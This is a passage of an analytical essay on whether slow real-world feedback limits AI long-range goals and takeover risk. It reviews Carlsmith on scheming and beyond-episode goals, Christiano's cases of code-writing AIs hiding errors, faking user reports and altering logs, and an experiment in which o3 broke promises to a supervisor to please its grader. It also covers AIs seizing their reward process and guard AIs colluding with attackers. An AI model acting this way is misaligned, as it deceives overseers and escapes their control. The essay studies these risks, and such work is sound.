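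Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Five years is still 15 times as long as four months. That is only 1.2 factors of ten, so Christiano might expect the skill to carry over. Ngo could reply that guessing Tesla's results next quarter has little in common with guessing whether Tesla will still be making cars in five years.

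Even a model that predicted accurately which companies will fail might have no idea how to save one.

### Running a real business

Trials with real businesses test action as well as prediction. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, Claude ran a shop for a month and lost money. Most of its decisions produced results within days, such as whether customers bought a drink at a new price. The model was several generations behind today's, so the loss is poor evidence about what current models can do.

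*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a newer model as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but excludes most whole jobs from that definition. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the tasks Mollick gave the model was to start a profitable business. Mollick had early access to the model, but the post appeared only on 9 November 2026, so any such business is still very young. Even a good first month would not show whether its customers will stay.

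A longer trial would be more informative, but no trial of a recent model can have run for five years yet, and results from one company would be weak evidence anyway. By the formula used earlier to size a trial of a single piece of advice, detecting that an adviser raises five-year success from 10% to 15% would take about 560 companies in each half of the trial.

A developer can't easily measure a model's long-range skill by testing it on old companies, because the model may have read how they ended. The tests with trustworthy scores cover at most a day for METR's original tasks, the time staff take to read the work for Epoch's, and about four months for Metaculus's. They are good evidence that models can plan, write software and predict the next quarter, but none of them measures skill at multi-year strategy.

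Most human strategists have no such measurement either. An investor with thirty years of experience has usually backed only a few dozen companies, many of them affected by the same booms and recessions. A founder choosing between that investor's advice and the adviser's would have to rely mainly on how well each explains a plan and how their shorter-term predictions have turned out.

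## Whether short training keeps an AI's goals short

An AI can be good at five-year strategy without having goals that extend that far. The start-up adviser might want only the investor's approval of this week's plan, and use everything it knows about year five to get it. It might flatter the investor, but it would have no reason to spend years trying to gain power. The most direct argument that slow feedback makes AI safer is that training can only reward what happens soon, so it will mostly produce systems like this.

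### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah made this argument in the June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer had raised a concern of Cotra's and Carlsmith's, that developers who give AIs inaccurate feedback may accidentally teach them to deceive. Shah agreed that this could happen easily, but didn't think it made a takeover the likely result. His reasoning was roughly:

1. Developers won't do reinforcement learning over year-long attempts. They may do it over a week or a month at most.
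2. By default, such training teaches an AI to get a high score by the end of that week or month, and to cheat where cheating helps.
3. An AI needs a much longer-range goal before taking over the world becomes a sensible step towards it.
4. So we shouldn't expect a goal of that kind by default.

The third premise relies on a familiar idea in AI safety, that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. But they help only if the AI has time to use them, so an AI that wants a high score on Friday gains nothing from influence it won't have until 2030.

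An AI with only short-term goals might still want control of its scoring system. Carlsmith notes that an AI trained on month-long episodes, and interested only in reward, would have an incentive to join any attempt to seize the reward process if that could increase its reward within the month. The third premise therefore depends partly on how fast an AI could take control, and it gets weaker as AI systems get faster and more capable.

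Shah conceded it was plausible that deception learned on short tasks would generalise to long ones, since he knew of no argument that rules this out, and he works on preventing it. But he didn't think this made it likely. He also took little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because the problems that first worried him, such as overseeing an AI whose arguments people can't follow, haven't really arisen yet.

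### The period that training actually rewards

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the second premise much more closely. It defines the episode that matters for an AI's goals as the period after an action in which consequences can still affect the weights. Carlsmith calls this the incentivised episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode can last at most six months, and it is usually much shorter.

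Strictly, an episode is the whole period that training rewards, but developers also use the word for any natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and the two can differ. In one test, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If training rewards only what happens within a day, the agent should learn to take the point, and agents trained with the basic policy-gradient method do. But Carlsmith describes experiments with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, in which two of five agents learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the method was supposed to ignore the next day's reward.

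Choosing among finished systems can also extend the period an AI's goals cover. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. That choice favours any agent that sacrificed earlier games to win the last one. Likewise, keeping the start-up adviser with the best five-year record slightly favours advisers that aim for five-year results, however short the training episodes were.

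Carlsmith's basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals, which look past this period, is that training gives them no direct support, because later events can't reach the weights. Training also penalises them whenever they lead the AI to give up reward now for something later. If the developer rewards the start-up adviser for sales at the end of the month, a version that cares about year five will refuse to offer ruinous discounts, score worse and get corrected. (In this case the penalty falls on the goal that the developer would have preferred.)

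### How longer goals could still arise

An AI trained on short tasks may still learn a goal with no time limit. In Carlsmith's example, a developer trains an AI to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The AI could learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or the goal of getting coins with no deadline. As long as collecting coins now doesn't reduce the number available later, both goals produce the same behaviour in training and earn the same reward. The goal without a deadline might be simpler for a network to represent. Even if it performs slightly worse, it might persist, because training doesn't remove every imperfection.

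An AI might also do well in training to protect a goal that extends beyond the training episode. If it understands that a low score will cause the training program to change its weights, and perhaps its goal with them, it has a reason to score well now, whatever it wants to happen later. Training then no longer penalizes beyond-episode goals, because the AI doesn't give up any reward for them. Carlsmith calls this scheming when the AI does it to gain power.

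Longer episodes probably make long-range goals more likely. Carlsmith's most concrete reason is that an AI trained over months gets more practice thinking about distant consequences, and develops habits of attention that could help it pursue a long-range goal. But he calls part of this intuition hazy, and points out that a month is very different from a trillion years.

For slow results, the more important case is short training that aims at a long goal. In Carlsmith's example, a developer rewards an AI now for actions that seem likely to raise a company's profit later, much as the investor's approval trains the start-up adviser. If this works as hoped, the adviser comes to care about the company's success in year five, a beyond-episode goal that the developer intended. This is more likely if the investor judges well and is hard to fool, since an adviser that tries to make the company succeed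 will then score at least as well as one that studies what the investor approves of.

Many long-range goals look the same to the investor. A plan may seem likely to make the company successful in three years, but the investor can't tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to other people. Training on the real result could distinguish the harmful plans from the others, at least if someone measured the harm. Carlsmith thinks the vagueness of the investor's judgment raises the risk of instilling a dangerous goal by accident.

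Slow feedback stops developers from training an AI on five-year results, but they can still want an AI that pursues such results, and the substitutes they use are attempts to get one. This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument that slow feedback will keep an AI's goals short. Developers already use short training this way to some extent. Carlsmith observes that a company trains a chatbot to be harmless using short conversations, but wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

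### What evolution suggests

Carlsmith also offers evolution as a precedent. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected anyone for the effects their actions would have in a trillion years. Yet some people, known as longtermists, try to influence events on that timescale. In the comments under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano added more ordinary examples. People want children even in circumstances unlike any their ancestors faced, and many care what their legacy will be long after they die. Both desires look like extensions of what evolution rewarded, although people also have plenty of desires that look like accidents.

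The example of human evolution shows that a selection process can produce goals that reach beyond anything it selected for, but it is weaker as a forecast of what short training will do to an AI. Evolution rewards planning over decades, because a parent's choices affect whether grandchildren survive, while an AI trained on month-long tasks gets no reward for planning that far ahead. People who organise their lives around the very distant future are also rare, and most seem to have reached that view through argument and culture rather than instinct. However, language models learn from the same arguments and culture before reinforcement learning begins, so they may reach that view too.

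Christiano thought AI could turn out differently because developers can choose training methods much more likely than evolution to generalise well. Shah could accept all of this, since it makes long-range goals plausible but not the default.

### Long goals that nobody asked for

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that powerful AI systems needn't have long-term goals. Christiano replied that they had considered only one source of such goals, developers who deliberately train AIs to make long plans, and he described two others.

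The comment *Mechanism 1* describes a business that trains an AI to write code. The business rewards the AI according to what happens in the first hour after the code goes live, such as how much computing it uses and what users report. This favours good code, but also code that hides errors, fakes user reports or alters the logs. Months later, the business discovers some of the tampering, perhaps because customers haven't come back. It labels those cases as examples of what not to do and adds them to the training data.

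The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would later discover. In the second case, it must care about what people will find out months from now, even though the business only wanted good code this week. Christiano's wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem soon enough to matter, if developers keep using roughly the methods of the time.

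It could happen even if the developer only discards bad systems and never trains on the late discoveries. In Christiano's example, 5% of AI systems have long-term goals, and the other 95% take any short-term chance to tamper. Suppose that late checks expose 90% of the short-term systems and none of the long-term ones. The long-term share of what remains is then:

5 / (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%

If the checks expose 99% of the short-term systems, the share of passing systems with long-term goals rises to 84%. Better checks therefore make the surviving systems more dangerous on average, unless the candidates included honest systems. Honest systems would also pass, and if they were common, the checks would mostly select for honesty.

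Edelman objected that much of the harm from tampering would fall on businesses themselves, so they would take it seriously. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting, which companies spend money to avoid. Hiding tampering almost perfectly also sounded very difficult to him, even for a superhuman AI. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits. He feared that this would lead businesses to a quick fix, because a little extra training removes almost any problem common enough to notice, and a company that holds out for a real solution may lose to one that doesn't.

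If Christiano is right, Shah's first premise is incomplete, because episodes might last a week while discoveries made a year later still shape the model. Discoveries that take a year allow only one round of correction a year, but that may be enough if Christiano is also right that a little late data can change a model's aim.

Christiano's other mechanism, in which an AI scores well to protect a later goal, needs no late feedback. He added that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead a capable AI to score well in training, while the only short-term goals that would do so are close to "score well" itself. He called it a messy empirical question which kind training would find, and put the chance of a serious problem that resists simple fixes at about 25%. Counting goals doesn't show how easily training reaches each of them, and a network that never acquires a long-term goal has none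 to protect.

### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more general objection, which is that skill at long tasks comes with something like wanting. On a long project, plans keep failing in ways that nobody predicted. An AI that finishes anyway must keep finding new routes to the same result, and Soares calls this behaviour wanting, regardless of what the AI feels. If he is right, short training can't produce an adviser that is skilled at five-year projects but indifferent to how they end.

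Carlsmith discusses a related view, which he associates with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that some of the work needed for AI safety is both too hard for people and so long-range that only an AI with long-range goals could do it. He responds with an example in which you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but don't know how. You ask an AI for the next step and reward it at once if the step looks good, and the AI cares only about that reward. If you can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to earn the reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to a billion dollars. Carlsmith suggests thinking of this AI as a series of separate agents that each want something soon.

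Together, the person and the AI would keep finding new routes to the same result, as Soares requires. The wanting would belong to the pair, and the person could stop it by no longer asking. I find this convincing for the start-up adviser, where the founders and investor can review each step. I find it less convincing for an AI that runs a company alone for months, because nobody else is there to notice that a plan has failed and ask for another.

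Carlsmith lists other limits. People may be unable to check steps in the hardest tasks, and developers may lack the control over an AI's goals needed to keep them short. Someone could also turn such an AI into a long-range planner fairly easily, or find that training a long-range planner directly works better. But if the supervision fails because the AI can make bad plans look good, the likely result is plans that don't work, which are much less dangerous than plans designed for a takeover.

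### A reward that comes a year after success

Byrnes's example of an AI promised a reward a year after it makes $1 billion concerns the AI's goals as well as its skill. An AI that wants the reward button pressed has to care from the first day whether the lawyers and accountants will find any wrongdoing. Byrnes considers "the human eventually approves" an obvious goal to give an AI and an easy one to train. He expects this goal to work well commercially until an AI becomes able to seize the button.

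This casts doubt on the words "after a week" in Shah's account of what training teaches. An AI that has learned to seek reward may seek only reward that arrives within a week, or it may seek reward whenever it comes, like the AI that simply wants gold coins. Every reward in its training came within a week, so training can't have favoured either goal. The example doesn't show which goal an AI would learn, because Byrnes assumes an AI that already responds to a distant reward.

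Commercial pressure may lead developers to choose AIs with longer-term goals, even if short training doesn't favor them. An AI that ignores any reward more than a week away is no use for a job whose results take years to arrive, so its developer will look for one that takes later rewards into account.

### Following instructions

Ngo expected a general motivation to follow instructions to carry over from short tasks to long ones. A developer can supply a huge variety of instructions, mostly in simulation, and the model has already learned from its training text what instructions are. That should be enough to specify the concept, but there will never be enough examples to specify a particular long-range aim such as reducing reports of crime.

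In the exchange with Christiano, Ngo also argued from the order in which an AI learns things. Early in training, it may have no concept of reward, just as people evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. But it reads instructions all the time, and what the person wants is a very good guide to what will earn reward. Its goals may therefore form around people's intentions before it learns anything about how developers score it. Ngo admitted that this argument is weaker where an AI can fool people, because looking obedient then earns more reward than being obedient. He hoped that AIs would be bad at fooling people for most of their training.

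Christiano thought that another goal, doing whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, fitted the same training at least as well. Both goals are equally unfamiliar over long periods, so the difference between short and long tasks gives no reason to prefer one. Where they conflict in training, seeking high ratings earns better ratings by definition. He also thought models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people label their answers. Still, he wasn't very pessimistic. He put the chance that developers get a good generalisation, if they really try, at no less than 25% to 50% and no more than 50% to 75%.

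Even if Ngo is right, an AI that follows instructions has goals that extend as far into the future as its instructions do. If a founder tells the adviser to make the company succeed over five years, the adviser immediately has a five-year goal. Safety then depends on the AI's obedience and very little on the length of its training episodes.

### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Shah's default lesson is to score well, and Ngo's is to do what people ask. Both lessons lead an AI to behave the same way whenever the scoring system rewards what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to tell the two lessons apart.

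Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They conveyed the preferences through training documents because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test and act accordingly.

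They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the earlier version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. In 14 coding evaluations, the researchers also set the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly chose the grader's style. When the researchers set users against leadership instead, its preferences changed comparatively little.

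The method passed a reasonable check. Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please on short programming tasks. But the finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

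The o3 result supports the first half of Shah's second premise, that reinforcement learning teaches a model to score well. It is also evidence against Ngo's hope that obedience forms early and lasts, at least for a model without safety training. But it provides no evidence on how far ahead the model looks, because an AI would break the promise whether it wanted a good score today, a good score whenever it comes, or to avoid changes to its weights so that it could pursue some goal in ten years. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish between an AI that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect another aim.

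### Which traits spread during training

Other researchers are trying to predict which tendencies training will amplify. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation that biologists use for evolution, the Price equation. In its toy model, where each action has a fixed trait score, the equation reduces to:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an action shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a round of training multiplies that action's frequency, with an average of 1. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when actions with the trait grow faster than the rest.

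Suppose that 10% of the start-up adviser's actions reflect a goal about year five. If those actions happen to earn more reward, and a round of training makes them 4% more common, their share rises to 10.4%. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the share reaches about 90% after 100 rounds. If those actions earn less reward than the others, their share shrinks, and if they earn the same, it stays near 10%. These cases match Carlsmith's analysis fairly well. A goal that reduces reward dies out, one that doesn't affect reward can remain, and one that happens to accompany good performance can spread even if training never rewards the distant results it concerns.

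In one set of runs, the researchers kept each action's reward the same across runs and varied which actions carried the trait. The reward changed in the same way during training in every run, but the trait did not. So a developer who watches only the adviser's rising score can't tell whether a long-range goal is spreading with it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a broader framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. They tested it on real language models and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework can, in principle, cover any measurable trait, but a goal's time span is hard to measure because an AI that wants coins for ten minutes and one that wants them forever may take the same actions in training.

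The variety of training may matter as much as its length. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, thinking about reward is useful in every environment, while other habits work only in some, so more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out very rare. Developers who can't train on slow results have good reason to use many kinds of quick tasks. If real models behave like the toy one, this could make AIs more interested in reward in general, and so more like the AI in Byrnes's example. The toy model doesn't show whether they would wait a year for it.

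In *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose effects on behaviour it wants to understand. The method that Højmark and colleagues used could probably test the effect of time span more directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders score work immediately, and another that graders wait a year to see how the work turned out. They could then give both copies a task with a shortcut that looks good at first but fails within months. If the copies behaved alike, that would support Shah. If only the second avoided the shortcut, it would be responding to a reward far later than any it had received in training.

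## What weak long-range judgement does to safety

If slow feedback leaves AI worse at decisions that take years to play out than at work someone can check the same day, AI might plan a takeover badly. It would also give poor advice on public policy, even as it kept getting better at writing software and holding people's attention. Whether people end up safer depends on how much long-range planning a takeover needs and how much people need AI's help with such planning.

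### Human leaders with short-term AI

Barak and Edelman make the most detailed case that weak long-range judgement protects against an AI takeover, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that comparing it with unaided people is misleading, because the people it faced would have powerful AI of their own. A takeover would therefore also require that, in several key areas, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful.

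Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An adviser might recommend that the human sell a product at a loss to raise market share, and the human can check that reasoning. The AI chief executive would gain an edge only from strategies that can't be explained this way. Chess has such strategies, since the only justification for sacrificing a queen may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that they work in business, because real events are too unpredictable.

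They compare this with weather forecasting, where sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage disappears further ahead. To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose a human forecaster's information loses 10% of its remaining value each month, and an AI's loses only 5%.

| Months ahead | Value left, human | Value left, AI | AI's advantage (points) |
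|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 12 | 28% | 54% | 26 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% | 4 |

The AI's advantage is largest at about a year and small at five years, but even a small advantage can add up to a large one over thousands of decisions.

Barak and Edelman's other evidence is weaker. On Swedish army entrance tests, men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer that quick information processing matters less for long-range leadership. Christiano called this the weakest point of the essay. Chief executives also need experience and other kinds of ability, boards don't always choose the best candidate, and high pay suggests that ability has a large effect on how companies do. The Swedish figures also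 cover only the range of human ability, so they are a poor guide to an AI far outside it.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with weather because temperatures return to a seasonal average, while wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. An AI can know that it will be better off with more money and computers without predicting the market five years ahead.

A footnote to the essay gives another reason to doubt the human-led firm. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now add nothing. Business is much less predictable than chess, so human partners may stay useful there for longer, but they could still eventually stop adding value.

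Forecasting contests may soon provide better evidence. AI teams now do about as well as professionals on questions that take up to four months to resolve. If the AI teams become much better than the professionals, extra intelligence must be useful at least that far into the future. If the two remain about equal for several years, that would support Barak and Edelman's argument.

Christiano agreed with much of this. He expected AI's comparative advantage to be in short, well-defined decisions, and thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay the point at which alignment problems become fatal, though not indefinitely. His main objection was that AI could develop long-term goals without anyone training for them.

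Christiano also doubted that people could rely on short-term AI to protect them. Barak and Edelman hope that it will help people secure their computers, for example by writing software mathematically proven safe from certain attacks. Christiano replied that if AI is superhuman at short tasks, people will depend on it to contain other AIs. If alignment problems are widespread, the AIs guarding people might join the ones attacking them. The human chief executive would be in a similar position, with a staff of engineers whose work no person could fully check.

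Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, where feedback arrives within minutes. Being bad at five-year strategy would therefore do little to stop an AI from taking over in a month, mostly by breaking into computers.

### Keeping tasks short on purpose

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI consists of many services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. The start-up adviser would become several services, such as one that drafts a price list by Friday and another that checks a contract, and none of them would need a goal for year five.

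Like Shah, Drexler argues that gathering resources makes sense only for an AI with goals about the future. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the current sentence and would have no further goal even if it were far more intelligent. Preparing for the future would only waste computing power, so developers who optimise for efficiency will tend to remove it.

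Drexler's reasons are about cost and how practical work divides into parts. Slow feedback gives developers another reason, since short tasks are the easiest to train on. But a task needs a limit on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the observation that an AI could pursue the best possible game of chess by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

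Drexler expects people to keep control of strategy even where AI is better at it. In missile defence and financial trading, anyone who waits for a human decision may lose, so competition pushes control towards AI. But strategy usually leaves time to think. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer a list of excellent options, and even a person in a hurry can choose one by instinct, so leaders would gain little by handing over the final choice.

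If AI is weak at long-range judgement, leaders have even less reason to let it choose between plans, but the plans it lists are also less useful. An AI adviser might offer a company's founders five plans that all look good this year and all fail in year four. The founders would then lose their company, even though making the choice themselves had protected them from an adviser with goals of its own.

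Bounded services also don't remove the danger from quick rewards. Drexler gives the example of a system trained by reinforcement learning, connected to the internet and told to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. Within days, it could profit by betting that a share price will fall, then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid to make it fall.

### A brake on self-improvement

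Silver and Sutton suggest that having to wait for results may improve safety by naturally limiting how fast AI improves itself. For example, even if AI helps to design a new drug, the trials still take time.

How strong the brake is depends on how much of the work is waiting. If a share s of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and AI makes everything else k times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

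Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and trials take up eight of those years. If AI makes the other two years' work ten times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.22. Even if AI did that work instantly, the factor would be only 1.25. When waiting takes up only a tenth of a project, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole project more than fivefold.

How much weak long-range judgement slows AI that improves AI depends on the share of AI research that needs such judgement. A computer can run and score many AI experiments without waiting for anything in the outside world, and weak long-range judgement seems to have slowed this research little so far. After eleven weeks of work with access to internal data and staff, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving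 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure, based on a combined benchmark score, as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the main figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

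*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Lorica points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Slow feedback should matter least on such tasks, so progress on long-range judgement could still be much slower.

Models complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and some evidence suggests that this gap is widening. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks models complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

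Slow judgement could still limit the pace of AI research later. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm. If such choices made up a quarter of the work and AI couldn't speed them up, research could never go more than four times faster. That limit matters because Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Nobody knows the real share, and even a fourfold speed-up would leave people very little time to react.

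Waiting for real results also slows down the people who check AI's decisions. If models keep improving at twice the old rate, they will make what used to be ten years of progress during a five-year trial of the start-up adviser. New drugs are held back until their trial results are in, but developers don't have to wait to see how the old models' advice turned out before releasing new ones.

### Strong persuasion and weak foresight

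If AI gets good at persuasion well before it gets good at policy, as Ought fears, the uneven progress is itself a danger, because society needs the slower skills to manage the effects of the faster ones. For example, someone has to work out what rules AI companies should follow, and it may take years to learn whether a rule was good.

Detecting a one-point gain in success takes about 28,000 attempts. For start-ups, that meant five years and a cost of $28 billion. A large company whose chatbot asks customers to buy something might make 28,000 attempts in an afternoon, and could then test another sales pitch the next day.

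Barak and Edelman are sceptical about superhuman persuasion, pointing out that being much smarter than a dog or a small child is little help in getting it to give up a bone or a toy. It is reasonable to doubt that an AI could talk anyone into anything, but an AI that raises sales or votes by one percentage point could still change who wins.

Competition can push in the same direction even when no one intends to deceive. Drexler, who is fairly optimistic about AI services, warns that companies fighting for market share may develop systems whose output is perversely attractive, like news that spreads whether or not it is true or food that sells whether or not it is healthy. The harm to people's understanding or health comes long after the sale.

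Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes where this could lead. It is easier to train AI to reduce reported crime than to make people safe, and easier to raise reported satisfaction than to help people live well. At first, the measures and the real aims improve together. Later, more and more of the improvement in the measures comes from hiding failures, discouraging complaints and the like. Society keeps getting better at producing whatever it can measure quickly, and people gradually lose the ability to steer it towards anything else.

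In this scenario, AIs that each pursue only this month's figures can together cause a loss of control, without any of them needing a secret plan that spans years. Barak and Edelman's reasons for doubting elaborate long-range strategies therefore don't count against the scenario. Poor foresight makes it more likely, because AI that was good at predicting slow consequences could warn people about problems the figures don't show.

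Ngo replies that late results can still be used to judge AI even when they are useless for training it. This is the main reason to think people would notice. Crime victims know what happened to them, and a researcher can survey them years later. How much this helps depends on whether anyone acts on the survey. A police department that has looked successful for five years will have defenders, and it may have AI that is very good at writing their arguments.

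### Harms that arrive after the reward

Slow feedback makes it harder to teach AI something useful, and it also prevents training from removing harmful behaviour. If the start-up adviser's reward is set after a month, damage that appears in year four can't lower it.

Suppose the adviser tells thousands of companies to stop hiring beginners and let AI do their work. Each company saves money at once. Ten years later, the industry is short of experienced staff because hardly anyone got a first job. Training on that shortage runs into the same three difficulties as training on late successes. There is only one such episode to learn from, the developer retired that version of the adviser long ago, and the shortage has many possible causes, so nobody can say how much of it the advice explains. Even training on each company's five-year result wouldn't help, since the advice may have been good for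 every company that followed it early.

Whether training merely overlooks a slow harm or actively encourages it depends on how the harm relates to quick rewards. Suppose the adviser drafts 1,000 plans and uses the one with the best first-month result. If early gains and late damage both follow bell curves, the chosen plan's expected late damage, measured in standard deviations from the average, is:

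expected late damage ≈ 3.24 × r

Here 3.24 is the number of standard deviations by which the early gains of the best of 1,000 plans typically exceed the average, and r is the correlation between early gains and late damage. When r is zero, the chosen plan is no more harmful than an average one. When r is 0.3, it does about one standard deviation more damage than average. When r is negative, choosing for early gains also makes the plan safer.

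Short-term gains and long-term harm are probably positively correlated in many cases, because a company can easily improve this month's figures in ways that hurt later results, such as skipping maintenance, borrowing, or wearing out its staff. The correlation won't be positive everywhere, since a plan that treats customers honestly may do well both this month and in year five.

Silver and Sutton propose correcting bad rewards along the way. If an AI starts maximising paperclip production, signs of human concern should change its reward long before it uses up the Earth's resources. This could work well for harms that people notice while they are still small. But the shortage of experienced staff may give no one cause for worry until year eight, when most of the people who might have joined as beginners are already in other careers.

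Human institutions also struggle with slow harms. Asbestos can take decades to cause disease, and builders used it for a long time before governments banned it. Once researchers understood the danger, one rule covered every builder, so nobody had to teach each one separately with thousands more cases. Developers can do something similar by forbidding known slow harms, or by having supervisors reject plans that risk them. A language model also starts out with much of what people have written about past mistakes. New kinds of slow harm are more difficult to prevent, and AI that works quickly in every part of the economy could produce many of them before the first becomes visible.

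### Whether the limit will last

Weak long-range judgement protects people only while it lasts, and developers have good reasons to overcome it. A business would pay far more for an AI that can run a product for three years than for one that needs new instructions every afternoon. Silver and Sutton recommend agents that learn over months or years, though they admit that such agents would give people fewer chances to intervene.

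The data problem may also ease without any breakthrough. A company that began recording its AI's business advice in 2023 will have five-year results in 2028, at almost no extra cost. The advice will come from an obsolete model and an older market, but a developer could still use the records to test a value function or correct a proxy. Developers will have more of these results as people keep using AI for decisions that take years to play out.

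Barak and Edelman end their essay by proposing more work on AI that is just as powerful but restricted to short time horizons. Under such a restriction, a developer would keep tasks short even after finding a way to train on long ones. If Barak and Edelman are right that long-term AI has little advantage, companies would give up little by following the restriction and may accept it. If they are wrong, the restriction matters much more, but any company that follows it may lose customers to one that doesn't.

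A law could remove that disadvantage by binding competitors as well. In 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable AI systems that plan towards a goal over a long period. Such a ban would still apply after training methods improved. It could also cover an AI that had picked up long-range skill or goals from short training, since the practical limit doesn't prevent an AI from doing so.

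The practical limit needs no inspectors or treaties, and it affects secret projects as much as public ones. But it can end without anyone outside a company knowing. If a developer finds a much better value function, the first sign outsiders see may be a product that is unusually good at strategy. A legal limit could require the developer to report such a result before building on it.

Regulators would face slow feedback too. To decide whether an agent is "sufficiently capable", they would ideally measure its skill at multi-year plans, but testing the start-up adviser directly would take more than a thousand companies and five years. They would have to rely on proxies they can check sooner, such as how a developer built the agent or how much computing its training used. These proxies could miss capable agents or flag less capable ones, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below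 the threshold.

A ban could also block useful work. Ought wants AI to help with forecasts and policies that cover decades, and some of that might need the kind of agent Cohen and colleagues would forbid. Drexler's arrangement, in which AI suggests options and people choose, could keep part of the benefit. But a simple program can call a short-term service every morning and carry out whatever it suggests, and the combination may pursue a five-year plan. Requiring a person to approve each step would help only if that person considered the suggestions, so lawmakers would have to decide how to treat someone who approves them all without reading them.
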